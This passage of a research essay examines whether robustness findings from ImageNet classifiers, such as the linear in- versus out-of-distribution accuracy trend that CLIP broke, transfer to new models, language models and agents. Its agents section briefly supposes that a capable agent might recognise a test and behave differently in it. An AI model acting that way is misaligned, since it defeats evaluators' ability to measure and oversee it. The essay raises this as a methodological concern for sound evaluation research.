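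In 2020, nobody knew what caused the linear trend. Recht and colleagues had offered a model in which all classifiers agree on which images are hard, but only as an illustration. The condition in Theorem 1, that a classifier must be independent of the direction of the shift, came after CLIP. The r² of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 measures how closely the tested models follow a line, but it can't distinguish a cause in neural networks from a cause in ImageNet.

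### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

The CLIP paper warned against generalizing too far from studies of ImageNet models, but that warning came after CLIP's results were known. A fair test of whether researchers could have foreseen those results has to use only the evidence available in 2020.

The study by Taori and colleagues already contained signs that models trained on extra data might depart from the linear trend. These models were its main outliers, especially on ImageNet-R, and the paper listed the effect of training data as an open question.

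Researchers could also have run a simple test for departures from the trend. In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that they departed from the CIFAR-10 line, which they noted agreed with earlier work. Google's researchers could likewise have tested their JFT-trained networks before fine-tuning them, as Andreassen and colleagues did in 2021. In that study, the network that matched CLIP's effective robustness had learned from class labels, so researchers could have found the departure before CLIP.

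The evidence on the other side was weak and inconsistent. The gains on ImageNet-V2 were small, and the large gains on ImageNet-R could have come from renditions in the training data, which later proved largely true. A careful reader could have concluded that the findings relied on an untested assumption about the image source, but could hardly have predicted that CLIP would lead by 35 points on sketches.

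### When a relation carries over

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they apply the results of a trial in one city to the people of another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) call a relation "transportable" if researchers can calculate it for the new population from the original study and observations of the new population. It is "directly transportable" if it is the same in both populations and needs no adjustment.

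Their example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well at any given age in both cities, then

effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers of age z)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 points in people under 50 and by 30 points in older people. If 30% of people in Los Angeles are 50 or older, the average effect there is 16 points. If the share in New York is 60%, the effect there is 22 points.

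Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age. Skill is correlated with age but does not influence the treatment. The 16 points apply unchanged if New Yorkers score differently only because they learn the language younger, but need adjusting if they score differently because they are older. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so whether to adjust the result cannot be determined from statistics alone. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that applying a result to another population requires knowing why the populations differ.

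They represent this knowledge in a "selection diagram", which has arrows from causes to effects and a marker S pointing at anything whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. The absence of a marker is itself an assumption, namely that the mechanism is the same. Their theory mainly concerns the effects of treatments, but they note that it can also help to transfer statistical findings such as a linear trend. A minimal diagram for ImageNet models and web-pretrained models would be

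S → training source → ID accuracy

S → training source → OOD accuracy

with network design and length of training as further causes of both accuracies.

CLIP has the same ID accuracy as a ResNet-101 but far higher OOD accuracy, so the training source must affect OOD accuracy by some route other than ID accuracy. S and OOD accuracy therefore remain connected when ID accuracy is held fixed, and the old line is not directly transportable. At least in this simple diagram, holding the training source fixed as well removes the connection. One can then extend the line from small models to large ones, or from one architecture to another, as long as the source stays the same.

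The diagram does not justify this for a new source. The 2020 study resembles a trial that enrolled nobody over 50. The weighting formula is still correct, but it requires a number that the trial never measured. The only remedy is to measure something in the new population, either by fitting a new line to web-pretrained models or by adding accuracy on web images to the prediction, as Shi and colleagues did with their two-variable baseline.

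### Reasons to expect findings to last

Despite this episode, there is a good argument that empirical findings about models generalize surprisingly far to later ones. Adversarial examples are the best illustration. Researchers discovered them in neural networks in 2013, a year after AlexNet. Since then, pretraining has become standard, architectures have changed, and models have learned to do new tasks from a few examples. Even so, they remain vulnerable, CLIP included, and adversarial training is still the main remedy, though only a partial one.

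Data efficiency is another example. From about 2016, researchers reported that pretrained networks needed fewer labelled examples than networks without pretraining, and that more and better pretraining data reduced the need further. At its limit, this trend leads to models that need almost no labelled examples, which fairly describes zero-shot CLIP. The linear robustness trend, however, seemed to rule out CLIP's results on shifted images. Both observations were sound, but it was hard to know which trend to extrapolate.

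The same argument implies that a network with reasonably diverse training data and high in-distribution accuracy should extrapolate in one of a few sensible ways on out-of-distribution inputs, even when its answer is wrong. A network trained on American street scenes might ignore the writing on a French sign or mistake the sign for a similar American one, but it should not respond at random. This is plausible for photographs, but Camelyon17 is a reason not to rely on it, since models with the same 95% in-distribution accuracy differed enormously on slides from a new hospital. One could reply that data from a few hospitals are not diverse, or that 95% is not high enough for a task with two answers. Both replies are reasonable, but they also show that the prediction depends heavily on what counts as diverse data and high accuracy.

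Extrapolating a robustness finding well depends on finding the right generalization. It was wrong to conclude that ImageNet accuracy determines accuracy under distribution shift. A much better generalization was that models trained in the ordinary way on one data source fall on the same line relating the two accuracies, and this still held after CLIP appeared.

Biology gives some encouragement that people can do this. In the mid-twentieth century, biologists known as the phage group chose to study viruses that infect bacteria because these were the simplest organisms available. Their work helped to found molecular biology, although some colleagues had thought the viruses too simple to reveal much about complex life. Jacques Monod's later research on how *E. coli* switches genes on and off helped explain gene regulation in far more complex organisms. Many of the essentials are the same in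 bacteria and people, though the details differ.

The analogy is imperfect because the phage biologists already knew a good deal about humans and other complex organisms, so they had some idea of what to look for in a virus. An alien scientist who had only *E. coli* and wanted to predict what the intelligent inhabitants of Earth are like might conclude that they reproduce by splitting in two and navigate by following chemical gradients. Researchers in 2020 were closer to the alien's position, because they had ImageNet models and had to guess what the next kind of model would be. Common ancestry also gives biologists a reason to expect common mechanisms across life on Earth, and that reason is weaker for neural networks, which are more loosely related.

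Past changes also suggest that future systems may differ in kind from present ones. Cheap storage made it practical to learn from large datasets in the 1980s and 1990s, and faster processors later made it practical to train deep networks. Large language models then began to perform tasks from a few examples in their prompt, although developers had not trained them specifically to do so. In 2021, researchers described networks that fitted their training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps but got almost nothing right on new examples until about 100,000 steps. Such changes seem to be getting more frequent, although a list of memorable examples tends to favour recent ones.

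The two arguments are compatible, because a sudden change can make the extrapolation of one quantity fail while other regularities hold. CLIP departed from the linear trend of ImageNet classifiers but remained vulnerable to adversarial images. Neither argument provides a way to predict which regularities will hold.

### Hindsight and base rates

A sceptic could object that any law can be saved by restricting it after exceptions appear. Models such as CLIP departed from the linear trend, so its defenders now say that each training source has its own line. If a model departed from the line for its training source, they could add another condition.

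The restricted law has, however, made predictions that could have failed. It implies that training on captions for ImageNet's photographs should not move a model off the ImageNet line, and that models trained on random subsets of a web dataset should share a line. Later experiments confirmed both. A looser statement such as "training data matter for robustness" would have been consistent with either outcome, so it is nearly useless for forecasting.

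The objection still has some force. Under the restricted law, a new source may have a different line, but the law doesn't predict where that line will be. The law also has to be stated for a specific test set, because the two CLIP models that Miller and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 were only slightly above the ordinary line. A forecaster who knew the law in 2020 would have avoided a mistake but would not have predicted CLIP's accuracy on sketches.

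One episode is not enough to estimate how likely other findings are to hold after the next change in training. The previous section's table lists more findings that held than weakened, but that proportion can't be used as a general rate because the findings overlap, researchers chose to retest the ones that interested them, and most of the evidence comes from a single family of models.

A single case is enough, however, to show that a close fit across many models is not enough to justify extrapolation. The trend fit about 200 models almost perfectly and then missed the next important one by tens of points. Knowing how often such trends fail would help in deciding how much to lower confidence in an extrapolation.

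### From image classifiers to language models and agents

Image classification is unusual in that the answers are short and checkable, the test sets are fixed, and the ImageNet variants use the same classes as the original. Findings from it may not generalize well to other kinds of system.

Miller and colleagues cite work that also found linear trends in object detection, natural language processing and the reconstruction of medical scans. Early evidence on pretraining was mixed outside vision as well. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* mentions one study in which pretraining improved relative robustness in sentiment analysis, and another that found little effective robustness among question-answering models. The paper also raises the question of whether zero-shot language models such as GPT would repeat CLIP's result.

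A newer study suggests that robustness in language models may be harder to summarise. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one shifted test also does unexpectedly well on others. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training used at most 128 examples from one dataset, and the team tested each model on seven others as training went on. For each checkpoint t and shifted test set d, they calculated

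e(t, d) = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy

This is effective robustness, though not called that, with checkpoints in place of separate models. They then measured how these differences correlated between pairs of test sets.

The correlations followed no general pattern. Scores on two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations. Raw scores also varied between tests. OPT models with 30 billion parameters, trained on one dataset, scored 86.0% on one shifted test and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

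The study covers only one task, and differences between checkpoints of the same run may be mostly noise, particularly for OPT, whose accuracy varied widely during training. Boglioni and colleagues also could not determine whether the test sets were in the models' pretraining data. Still, the result is evidence against treating robustness as a single quantity. CLIP's results had already hinted at this, since its lead over ResNet-101 ranged from 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2 to 74.4 on ImageNet-A.

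The step to agents, systems that take a series of actions, is larger because an agent's actions partly determine the situations it will face, whereas an image classifier has no influence on which picture comes next. The theorem behind the linear trend relies on the shift being independent of the models. Miller and colleagues show that if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, the relation between the two accuracies can become highly non-linear. An agent is not such an adversary, but its distribution shift depends partly on its own actions, so one cannot simply assume that independence. A capable agent might also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which would make good measurements hard to obtain.

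So neither the slope nor the height of the ImageNet line applies to agents. The same reasoning error could easily recur, though, because it only requires that the tested systems share something important that a successor lacks.

### Checks for a present-day finding

Authors often list reasons why their results may not apply elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim call these "threats" and contrast them with "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which a result would carry over. The assumptions are more informative for anyone who wants to use a finding, but Pearl and Bareinboim observe that stating one invites criticism, while citing threats makes a researcher look prudent.

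A good way to uncover them is to list everything the tested models share. This is easy for *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025), which tested only models from Meta's LLaMA family to hold architecture, tokenizer (the program that splits text into units) and pretraining data constant. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of model size, but the conclusions may not transfer to other families, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Training on random subsets of ImageNet similarly isolated the effect of dataset size, but the conclusions might not transfer to other data sources.

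*RACC* (2026), a paper on methods for testing the safety of language models, used models with different training data and alignment strategies, but all had between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The paper leaves open whether its method can be applied to much larger models. The method also needs access to a model's internal activations, which the developers of closed models do not provide.

It is harder to list what the tested models have in common when the sample looks diverse. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) examined how changes of context affect the safety of twelve language models, four proprietary and eight open, from ten developers. That range makes it less likely that a result reflects one company's habits. But all twelve were trained on large collections of text and then trained further to follow instructions and avoid harm. If all of them were brittle in the same way, the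 cause could be language models in general or this shared training, and testing a thirteenth model of the same type would not show which.

After listing the shared features, the next step is to ask which one is most likely to change and whether anyone has varied it on its own. In 2020 that feature would have been the source of the images, which had changed only in models that also differed in many other ways. If a controlled experiment is too expensive, testing even one model from outside the group can still be worthwhile, even if it performs worse overall. The ImageNet classifiers that departed from the CIFAR-10 trend line were useful in this way, regardless of their accuracy.

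Exceptions to a trend deserve close study even when they are rare. Only a few of the 204 models were well above the line, and averaging over all of them would have hidden the one kind of intervention that later made a large difference. Using several shifted test sets also helps, because a model's lead on one may not appear on another.

A proposed mechanism is more credible if it has correctly predicted a failure, as the Gaussian model did when it implied which kind of noise would break the linear trend on CIFAR-10. Before relying on a trend, one should also confirm that the candidate models belong to the family for which it holds. Miller and colleagues suggest that where the correlation property holds, choosing the model with the best ID accuracy also gives the best OOD accuracy. Someone who applied this rule to zero-shot CLIP and its linear probe would pick the probe, which is less accurate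 on renditions.
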